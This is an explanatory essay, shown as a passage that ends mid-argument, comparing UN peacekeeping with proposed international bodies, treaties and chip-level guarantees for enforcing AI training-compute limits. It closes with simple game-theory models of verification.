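# Lessons from International Peacekeeping for Enforcing Global AI Safety Rules

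## What do UN peacekeepers do, and what would AI enforcers do?

United Nations peacekeepers are UN-authorised soldiers, police and civilians deployed, with the consent of the main parties to a conflict, to help keep or restore peace. The first mission began work in 1948. Since then the UN has deployed 71 missions, according to the President of the General Assembly at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General* (August 2026). Depending on the mission, peacekeepers watch a ceasefire line, stand between two armies, protect civilians, help disarm fighters or support an election. They work inside a sovereign state, called the host state, whose government can make the work easy or nearly impossible. More than 4,500 peacekeepers have died on missions, according to Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026).

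Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have an international body enforce AI limits, meaning binding international rules on how anyone may develop or deploy advanced AI. No such body exists. If states created one, its staff, like peacekeepers, would work inside countries whose governments might tire of them. Peacekeeping is worth studying because it is the longest record of international staff working inside states that can obstruct them. The comparison is loose in places, and arms-control inspection is a closer precedent for some tasks.

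### How a mission comes about

The UN has no army of its own, although its founders meant it to have something like one. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose binding measures, including force, and provides for member states to make troops available to it. Dorn's *The Evolution of Peace Operations* describes how the Cold War prevented this. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping. Diplomats improvised it, starting with unarmed observers in the Middle East in 1948.

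Armed peacekeeping dates from the Suez Crisis of 1956. Israel invaded Egypt in late October, and France and the United Kingdom quickly followed. French and British vetoes had paralysed the Council, so the General Assembly took over and created the United Nations Emergency Force, some 5,000 troops who separated the Egyptian army from the withdrawing invaders. Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, set the terms, and most of them survive. The Secretary-General would hold operational control. The troops would come from member states other than the five permanent members of the Council, and the UN would pay those states a given amount per soldier and per piece of equipment. The force would favour neither side and would shoot only in self-defence. (The bar on permanent members has since lapsed: China and France both have several hundred soldiers or more in UN missions today.)

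Today the Security Council normally decides whether to start a peacekeeping mission. Before it decides, according to the UN Peacekeeping website, there are consultations with the potential host government, the other parties on the ground, regional organisations and states that might contribute troops. The Secretary-General may ask for a strategic assessment of the options. A technical team then assesses conditions in the field.

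The Council adopts a resolution containing a mandate, which sets out the mission's tasks and powers. Mandates usually run for a limited period, so the Council must renew them and can change the terms each time. On 12 November 2026 it voted unanimously to extend the mission in the Central African Republic, MINUSCA, until 15 November 2027. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026) reports that the same resolution set ceilings of 12,000 military personnel, 2,265 police and 40 corrections officers. The military ceiling fell by 2,046 and the police ceiling by 734. Within these ceilings, the number of people who actually arrive depends on what states offer and what the UN can afford.

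Even after a UN vote authorises a mission, peacekeepers need the host state to let them move around the country. The UN therefore negotiates a status-of-forces agreement with the host, covering the mission's movement, immunities and legal position. Hammarskjöld's agreement with Egypt became the model. Dorn explains that without the immunities, a host government could use its own courts to put pressure on mission staff. But the mission still relies on the host's own officials to honour the agreement at checkpoints.

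Countries that contribute troops place them under the mission's commander but keep disciplinary and criminal authority over them, so a UN general can send a soldier home but cannot put one on trial. The money comes mainly from assessed contributions, the shares of the peacekeeping budget that member states are obliged to pay. The US share is more than 26% and China's is nearly 24%, according to The Business Standard's *UN to slash a quarter of peacekeepers globally over lack of funds*. Unpaid US contributions caused much of the recent reduction in peacekeeping.

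The UN's practice of having permanent international staff run field missions came about by accident, and it bears directly on the design of any new enforcement body. Several early missions, in Greece, Indonesia, Korea and Palestine, consisted of national representatives from both Cold War camps. They had to wait for instructions from their capitals before they could vote or act, and Dorn describes the result as slow and often intractable. This began to change in 1948, after an extremist group assassinated Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. Bernadotte had reported directly to the Security Council. His successor, Ralph Bunche, reported to the Secretary-General, and the observers' chief continued to do so after Bunche left. From then on, permanent international staff ran the field missions, and most disputes between capitals took place in New York instead of at the ceasefire line.

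### Three principles

UN Peacekeeping lists three principles that still guide its missions: consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence and defence of the mandate.

Consent comes first because the other two principles depend on it. The main parties to the conflict accept the mission and commit themselves to a political process, which gives the UN the political and physical freedom to act. Without consent, according to the UN's own text, a mission risks becoming a party to the conflict. A government consents formally once, when it agrees to a mission's presence. It also gives or withholds consent every day, when it decides whether to issue visas, clear flights and let convoys pass. A government can withdraw either kind of consent. Egypt ordered the Emergency Force out in 1967 as it prepared for war, and the force left.

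Impartiality means a mission applies its mandate to all sides alike. Observers who report ten violations by one army and none by the other are still impartial if that is what happened.

The third principle has broadened over time. Hammarskjöld's version allowed force only in self-defence. The later phrase "defence of the mandate" can allow much more, depending on what the mandate contains. If the Council tells a mission to protect civilians, defending the mandate can include firing on a militia that is attacking a village but has not attacked any peacekeepers.

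### Observers, multidimensional missions and enforcement

The oldest kind of peacekeeping mission only observes. The United Nations Truce Supervision Organization, or UNTSO, was the first official peacekeeping operation and is still running. The Security Council created it to oversee the ceasefire it had called for during the Arab-Israeli war of 1948. UNTSO's observers are unarmed officers who check whether each side is keeping to the terms, investigate incidents and report what they find. Dorn points out that, despite the word "supervision" in its name, conditions rarely give a mission like this authority over the parties. The observers can calm a local commander down or bring a serious violation to the attention of the Council, which decides what happens next.

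Multidimensional missions developed after the Cold War, mostly in response to civil wars. MINUSCA, in the Central African Republic, is a large current example. Its main task is to protect civilians, but it also supports the country's peace accord and helps restore state authority, according to MINUSCA's *COMMUNIQUÉ DE PRESSE* (2026). Elsewhere, such missions have demobilised fighters, retrained police, helped to organise elections and advised on judicial reform. UN missions even served as the government for a time in Kosovo and Timor-Leste, according to *UN Peacekeeping is in Decline, What Does this Mean for Global Governance?* (Campbell and Cunningham, 2025). Multidimensional missions are intrusive, but they have mostly worked with the host government's agreement and alongside its officials.

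Peace enforcement, unlike peacekeeping, is coercive action, up to and including war, that the Security Council authorises under Chapter VII. It does not always need the consent of the parties. The classic case is the Korean War of 1950–53. The UN sanctioned the force that fought North Korea, but the United States led it, and the UN Secretariat supplied neither direction nor logistics. UN peacekeepers still do not directly take part in enforcement operations, according to Global Issues, though UN missions have worked alongside them in Haiti, Mali and Somalia. Guterres told the General Assembly in August 2026 that regional organisations or coalitions of willing states might sometimes be justified in leading enforcement operations.

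The boundary between peacekeeping and enforcement is less clear in the field than on paper. Dorn lists robust combat among the tasks of newer UN missions, and a battalion that attacks a militia to protect civilians can look like an enforcement force to that militia. The legal difference still matters for AI, because the host government has agreed to the battalion's presence, while enforcement against North Korea went ahead without its consent.

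### How large UN peacekeeping is now

UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* lists 11 current operations. They are in Western Sahara, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Golan, Cyprus, Lebanon, Abyei (which Sudan and South Sudan both claim), Kosovo, South Sudan, India and Pakistan, and the Middle East (UNTSO). There were 16 in 2016. The Security Council has created no new peacekeeping operation since the one in the Central African Republic in 2014, although the number of wars has grown since then.

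The number of peacekeeping personnel has fallen faster than the number of missions. Personnel peaked at 107,805 in April 2015, according to the monthly tables of the United Nations (2026). These tables count soldiers, police and military observers, including a few in political missions. The later figures are as follows:

| Date | Uniformed personnel |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | 100,376 |
| December 2024 | 61,201 |
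| September 2025 | 60,567 |
| December 2025 | 49,251 |
| February 2026 | 47,298 |

The number of UN peacekeepers, including police, staff officers and observers, fell by about 39% between 2016 and February 2025, from about 100,000 to 61,353. A widely repeated version of the decline puts the 2025 number at about 52,000. Campbell and Cunningham give 52,486, a fall of 48%, but this matches the UN's February figure for troops alone. More than 11,000 people left in the last three months of 2025 as the UN cut missions for lack of money, and by December the total was below 50,000.

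The number of peacekeepers has kept falling. *UN peacekeeping in crisis* (Adebajo, 2026) puts it at 44,208 in June 2026. That count probably omits some people included in the UN's monthly tables, since the paper's figure for June 2024 is about 1,600 lower than the UN's, so perhaps half of the apparent drop since February comes from a difference in definition. The trend is still clearly downward. The mission in Lebanon begins to draw down in December 2026, and the ceilings in the Central African Republic have just come down too.

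### The four jobs in enforcing an AI limit

Strictly, enforcement means imposing a consequence for breaking a rule. People also use the word loosely for three earlier jobs, but it is clearer to treat these separately: setting the rule, detecting a possible breach, and judging whether it is one. Checking whether a party is keeping to an agreement is called verification.

A cap on training compute makes a plain example. Training compute is the amount of computation that goes into training an AI model, and engineers measure it in operations, each one roughly a single addition or multiplication. For the main training phase of a language model there is a standard rule of thumb:

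operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and later phases of training add more. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

*Setting the rule* would require states to choose a compute cap and define what counts toward it. To avoid later disputes, the treaty would have to specify whether the count includes failed training runs, or the compute used when one model generates training data for another. States would also need a way to revise the cap, because better methods get more capability out of the same compute.

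*Detecting a breach* means finding out what happened inside a data centre. A modern AI chip under real working conditions might plausibly perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, reaching the cap takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which is about 96 days on 30,000 chips or 289 days on 10,000. An inspector who walks into a hall of 30,000 busy chips cannot tell from that visit alone whether they are training a forbidden model, training several small permitted ones, or answering customers' questions. The inspector needs months of records and some way to verify them, which requires continuing access that the host government can grant or withhold.

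*Judging* means deciding whether a developer has broken the rules when the evidence doesn't settle it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. The logs might show 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the developer says a tenth of them belonged to an abandoned experiment. Or a company might train a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, rename it, and train it with as many again. A technical secretariat, a court or a board of member states could decide whether these are violations. Members of a board might wait for instructions from their governments, as members of the old UN commissions did.

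*Imposing a consequence* could mean ordering a developer to stop a training run or delete a model, cutting off access to new chips, imposing economic sanctions or, in the extreme case, using force. The body that detects and judges violations need not hold any of these powers. If the offender is a permanent member of the Security Council or an ally of one, a veto can block the Council from using its own powers.

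Compared with this list, most peacekeepers have a narrower job than the word "enforcer" suggests. In the Middle East in 1948, the Council called for the ceasefire, UNTSO's observers detected violations, and the Council kept the power to judge them and decide the consequences. Soldiers in the Central African Republic sometimes do more, since a patrol that stops an attack on a village detects, judges and acts within a few minutes. But it acts against an armed group, in a country whose government wants the mission there. Acting the same way against the government would risk losing the consent the mission depends on. Under a compute cap, the suspect would often be the host government or a company it values highly. International staff could still count chips and read logs for as long as the host let them in. Shutting down a data centre against the host's wishes would be enforcement in the Chapter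 VII sense, and in Korea states did that work with their own armies.

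## Which bodies have been proposed to enforce limits on AI?

Proposals for enforcing AI limits follow five main designs. The UN could run an inspection body that reports breaches to the Security Council. States could set up a treaty inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The United States and China could check on each other. A coalition of states could deny AI chips to everyone outside it, or manufacturers could build the rules into the chips. The coalition design has a detailed draft treaty, with articles on inspection, disputes and military action. Governments have so far agreed only to measures much weaker than any of the five.

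### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN has two new institutions for AI, but neither enforces limits. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence, and that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a voice. He urged states to use both to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks.

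A day earlier, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres had asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the starting point could be an agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. This would set rules and provide some means of detecting breaches, but it leaves open who would judge a breach and what the consequences would be. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will be in charge for most of that year. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of that successor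 critical.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more specific, but it is a declaration, not a treaty. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep a means of shutting models down, including during training. Developers also commit to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The signatories see value only in "exploring whether" a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The declaration does not cap compute, provide for international inspectors or set penalties.

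By the Dutch count, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed and so have made promises that their government has not.

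Several leaders of American companies signed a separate domestic pact in September 2026 at a meeting that Donald Trump convened. It relies mostly on the companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and is morally but not legally binding.

At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A week earlier, Koh and Walton (2026) had argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*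 that warnings from AI leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

The US government disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Any design that needs American consent would therefore have to overcome this opposition. China called for shared global governance at the same meeting (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*). The United Kingdom plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 next year.

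### A UN body that reports to the Security Council

Less has been written about a UN oversight body backed by the Security Council than about the other designs. Guterres has asked for independent oversight, and the UN Charter already gives the Council powers that could support it. If the Council created the body under Chapter VII, as it created a weapons-inspection commission for Iraq in 1991, all 193 member states would have to cooperate without signing anything new. A Council resolution or a separate treaty would have to set the compute cap.

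UN staff would inspect data centres and report to the Security Council, which would judge the case. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether there is "any threat to the peace", not whether a developer exceeded a cap. A training run 5% over the limit would be a breach, but few governments would call it a threat to peace. If the Council did find a threat, it could order the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" under Article 41 and use force under Article 42.

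A UN Security Council decision to enforce limits on AI would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, are both permanent members. The Council would find it much easier to act against a state with little advanced AI.

### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

The IAEA works through agreements with individual states. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear-weapon state accepts a safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. If inspectors find a problem, the agency's Director General reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board decides that the state has failed to comply, it calls on the state to comply and reports the case to the Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's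 technical help and suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions.

Under this model, states would declare their data centres and large training runs to an AI inspectorate, whose inspectors would compare the declarations with chip inventories and usage records. A board of member states would judge suspected breaches against a written agreement, and the Security Council would become involved only after that judgment. This order is the main difference from a UN body that reports directly to the Council, and it means there would be an official finding that a state had broken the rules even if a veto blocked punishment.

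PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an agency of this type, proposes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this and other proposed thresholds, and also proposes its own treaty. Under that treaty, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance once a compute threshold was passed. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits instead of a single agency. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, which is a more direct power than any the IAEA has. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article that proposes a similar arrangement, says a network of institutes already exists but leaves out China.

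States would need a reason to join. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. An equivalent offer for AI might include shared regional pools of AI chips, which participants at the Barbados summit proposed so that poorer countries could have a basic level of computing power.

The nuclear model is technically harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that "computations do not leave physical traces". An AI treaty would also have to create its inspectorate from nothing, whereas the IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it most of its present work.

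### Reciprocal verification between the United States and China

A deal between two countries does not require nearly every country to agree. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through one such deal as a test case, not as a draft treaty. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, and undeclared ones would be illegal. Daley gives no number for the threshold, and the deal would not cap the size of a model. It is meant to give each government warning, since neither wants to be surprised by the other.

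Each country would pass laws requiring its AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could request managed access, meaning a visit on terms that protect unrelated secrets. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

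The advance agreement matters because a body with two equal members has no third vote to break a tie. If China said a run had been declared and the United States said it had not, the secretariat could set out the evidence, but each government would decide for itself whether to apply the agreed consequence. The body would also need the cooperation of third countries to work, because they host relevant chips and cloud services.

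Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and Chinese governments. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit.

The argument depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. If both prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and good verification may be enough to sustain the deal. But if one would rather win alone, it has a reason to cheat even when the other complies, and only the threat of consequences can stop it. Daley argues that if a lead in AI turns out to be durable and decisive, the country that is behind will welcome monitoring, while the leader will have little reason to accept it.

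Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which also makes a first-mover advantage tempting.

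### A coalition that denies chips to outsiders

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the most detailed of the five designs, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and describe their numbers as best guesses.

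Any state could join, and those that stayed out would have trouble buying AI chips and chip-making equipment, because Article VI creates a "presumption of denial" for sales to them. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, although the new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would track every sale. The ISIA would draw its regular budget from assessed contributions on a scale based on the UN's.

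#### What the draft would limit

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, hand over the training code and wait for approval. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would be approved automatically, though the agency could extend that deadline. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.

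These are low limits. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would just reach the banned level, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would need 120 times that level.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where the agency would monitor it continuously. The low threshold would limit how much computation an undeclared cluster could perform. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a cluster of 30,000 would need 23 hours.

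#### Who would inspect and judge

The ISIA's staff would carry out inspections. Under Article VII, they could use cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips, and could rerun a declared job to check that the declaration was true. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Article X provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. A member can request one, and a majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve it. The host state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspection team. The agency could conduct at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Daley recounts that when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, the Soviets had offered three inspections a year and the Americans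 wanted seven.

The Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Eight votes would approve a challenge inspection, so the permanent members could not block one by themselves. They also could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because the other ten members would make up the required two-thirds. The United States, China and Russia would have to agree to this large change from the Security Council when they joined.

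Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation notifies that member, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the Executive Council can take up the case and decide whether there was a violation. It would not need to prove what the developer intended, because Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

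#### What would follow a breach

After finding a violation, the Council could "require relinquishment of AI hardware" or "call for sanctions". It could also recommend Protective Actions under Article XII of the draft, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

A member state does not need the Council's permission for such an attack. Under Article XII, where there is credible evidence, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate". The target can be a member or a non-member. The attacker should first try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency, and must publish its reasons. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Members also promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation or retaliate against it.

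The draft has two ways of deciding that a breach occurred. Under Article XI, fifteen states weigh the evidence together, while Article XII lets one state with sufficient military power act on its own reading. The second route avoids deadlock but gives up much of the impartiality that an international body is supposed to provide. In a talk on a closely related proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher also lists sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

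Leaving the treaty would not restore a state's freedom to train large models. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. The departing state would also have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently, and it would remain open to attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A host government that stopped consenting to inspections would therefore risk far more than Egypt did when it expelled the UN Emergency Force in 1967.

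### Rules built into the chips

The last design moves some of the enforcement into hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put a second processor alongside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor would monitor the AI chip and block work that broke a rule. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules after the chips had been sold, for example to lower a compute cap.

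No single chip would come close to a cap of, say, 10²⁴ operations, so the guarantee processors would have to exchange secure records and add up the operations across a whole training run. A simpler rule could limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires heavy traffic between chips, and answering users' questions usually requires less, so the limit could slow forbidden training without stopping ordinary use. Article VII of the draft treaty would allow restrictions like this, as well as devices retrofitted to existing chips.

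The members would formally be the states that make and buy the chips, although only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Buyers would come under the rules by using the chips. The chips would do routine checks and, as an immediate response to a breach, block the job from running. People would still have to check that nobody had opened the casings, find older chips without the device and settle disputes about the rules.

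The most important political decision would be who could update the rules. If one government held the cryptographic keys, it could use them to shut down a rival's AI industry. The parties could require several governments to approve each update, but then any government whose approval was necessary could block a change. Daley's caution about cryptographic verification also applies here, since a protocol can limit what it reveals but can't determine who should judge ambiguous evidence.

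This kind of hardware would depend less on a host government's daily cooperation than the other designs would. UN peacekeepers need someone to let their convoys through, while a chip with the rule built in would keep applying it until someone defeated the device.

### The five designs compared

| Design | Who joins | What is limited | Who inspects | Who judges a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
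| UN body | All UN members, if the Security Council acts under Chapter VII | No agreed threshold | UN staff | Security Council, subject to veto | Sanctions or force |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | States that sign the treaty | Large training runs; PauseAI proposes 10²⁵ operations | Agency inspectors | Board of member states | Demand to comply, loss of benefits, referral to the Security Council |
| US–China deal | The two governments, with help from chip-hosting states | Undeclared runs above an unspecified threshold | Joint secretariat | The two governments, by criteria agreed in advance | Closer inspection or loss of market access |
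| Coalition treaty | Willing states | Runs above 10²⁴ operations; post-training above 10²³ | ISIA staff | Executive Council, or one state acting alone | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or military strikes |
| Rules in chips | States that make and buy the chips | Whatever rule the parties install | Guarantee processors, with human checks | The device in routine cases, people in disputes | The job does not run |

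The designs agree more on what to limit than on how to punish violations. Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals for international agreements set a threshold in training compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and computing hardware is physical, countable and made by few companies. The threshold is a first filter that identifies models needing closer attention, but it does not establish that they are dangerous.

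The numbers themselves vary enormously. The review gives these figures for the point at which each proposal starts to regulate:

| Proposal | Operations |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Bilge | 10²³ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ |

The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest. At the speed assumed above, a single chip would pass Miotti and Wasil's threshold in about a month. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order that Trump has since revoked required reports above 10²⁶.

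Some proposals add higher tiers. Miotti and Wasil would allow only a multinational consortium to train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Bilge would reserve work above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Either arrangement would limit advanced AI while giving member states a share in it. However, it would also make the international body a developer, with an interest in the rules it had to follow.

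There is wide agreement that any threshold would need regular revision, but less on how often. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to review thresholds. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggest reviewing them as often as every couple of months. The draft coalition treaty lets the agency's Director-General change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

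Many proposals would also test a model's capabilities before allowing further development or release. Testers can find dangerous abilities but cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, which would let an inspectorate refuse permission when the tests were inconclusive. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Under that approach, the developer could continue after an inconclusive test.

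## How far does the comparison with peacekeeping hold?

The comparison holds best when rivals would both prefer to keep an agreement but do not trust each other, and it is much weaker when one of them wants to cheat. Peacekeepers seldom have the weapons to stop an army, so if a ceasefire lasts longer with them, it must be because they affect each side's decisions.

A ceasefire depends on reciprocity. Each army holds its fire because it expects the other to shoot back. In *Interstate Peacekeeping*, Fortna (2004) describes three ways this can fail. One side may attack deliberately. Both may fear a surprise attack, leading one to strike first even though neither wanted war. Or a patrol may stray over the line, and retaliation may grow into full-scale fighting. Peacekeepers can reduce these risks by deterring attacks, reducing uncertainty about intentions and keeping accidents from escalating.

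### What peacekeepers change

Fortna finds only limited evidence that peacekeepers make an attack harder or more damaging for the attacker. A buffer force stands between the two armies, and observers make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, but neither can hold off a national army. Bad publicity might deter a government that relies on foreign aid or weapons. In 1965 Pakistan sent guerrillas across the ceasefire line in Kashmir instead of invading openly, which Fortna takes as a sign that the UN observers there limited its options. The observers did not prevent the war, and the Secretary-General, U Thant, chose not to publish their reports.

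AI inspectors would likewise make cheating only modestly harder. Cameras in every large data centre would not stop a government determined to train a forbidden model, but they would push the work into a smaller secret site, where it would take longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that violators would prefer to use the monitored clusters, because those hold so much of the available compute.

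The evidence that peacekeepers reduce uncertainty is stronger. An army knows when it is under fire, but it lacks a witness whom other governments will believe, since an aggressor usually claims that the other side started it. Consenting to peacekeepers also suggests that a government does not plan to attack, because a government with such a plan has a reason to keep them out. When Egypt expelled the UN Emergency Force in 1967, Israel took this as a sign of an imminent attack and struck first.

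For rival AI developers, the equivalent would be an inspector who could tell Washington that a vast new data centre in China was being used to answer customers' questions, and tell Beijing the same about one in Texas. A government that expelled the inspectors would alarm its rival even if the inspectors had found nothing wrong.

The evidence is fairly clear that peacekeepers keep accidents from escalating. In the early 1950s, UN observers investigated clashes between Israel and Syria over matters as small as fishing rights in Lake Tiberias, and usually kept the violence down. After El Salvador and Honduras fought a war in 1969, the Organization of American States sent observers, withdrew nearly all of them within six months, and had to send them back when clashes resumed. It ended the mission in 1971, and serious fighting broke out again in 1976. In *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, Fortna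 told Legatis that an investigation gives a government a "third option" besides ignoring a violation, which looks weak, and retaliating, which risks war.

An AI agreement would produce many small incidents too. A company might miscount an abandoned training run, or start a run a week before declaring it. If the other government could only ignore the incident or resume its own forbidden training, a clerical error might end the agreement. A joint inquiry would give both governments time to find out what happened before deciding how to respond.

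In the same interview, Fortna adds that peacekeepers in civil wars also help by pressing both sides to honour the political settlement, so that neither feels it is losing out under the peace. In Mozambique, UN money helped the rebel movement RENAMO become a political party. An AI agreement that froze one country in second place could create the same kind of grievance, which counting chips would not resolve.

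### A game of mistrust

Two small games show when observers are enough. In both, two governments have agreed not to train models above some limit. In the mistrust game, the payoffs to each government are:

| | The other complies | The other violates |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 4 | 0 |
| It violates | 3 | 2 |

Neither government wants to cheat a partner that is complying, since 4 is more than 3. But complying alone is the worst outcome. If a government thinks the other will comply with probability p, it does better by complying when

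4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 2/3.

At p = 1/2, complying is worth 2 on average and violating is worth 2.5, so even a government that would like the agreement to succeed breaks it out of fear.

Observers can solve this problem without any power to punish. Suppose a government starts with a probability of p = 1/2 that the other side is complying, and inspectors would catch 60% of violations and never raise a false alarm. If they report no violations, that probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. That is enough, even though the inspectors would miss 40% of violations. They have to reassure the other government in the same way, or it will break the agreement out of fear.

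*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is this kind of game. An AI system powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage would also bring a high risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of a seizure of power at home. On that view, no government should want to build one if its rivals hold back. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will comply is more than 1/9. Verification can therefore be less accurate when both sides would lose more from a race.

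### A game of temptation

Now suppose joint compliance is worth 3 to each government and violating alone is worth 4. Each government then wants to cheat even if it is certain the other will comply. Reassurance does not help here, and a clean inspection report may even encourage a government to cheat by confirming that its rival is complying.

Let q be the probability that inspectors detect a violation, and F the penalty that follows. A government complies when

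4 − qF ≤ 3, or qF ≥ 1.

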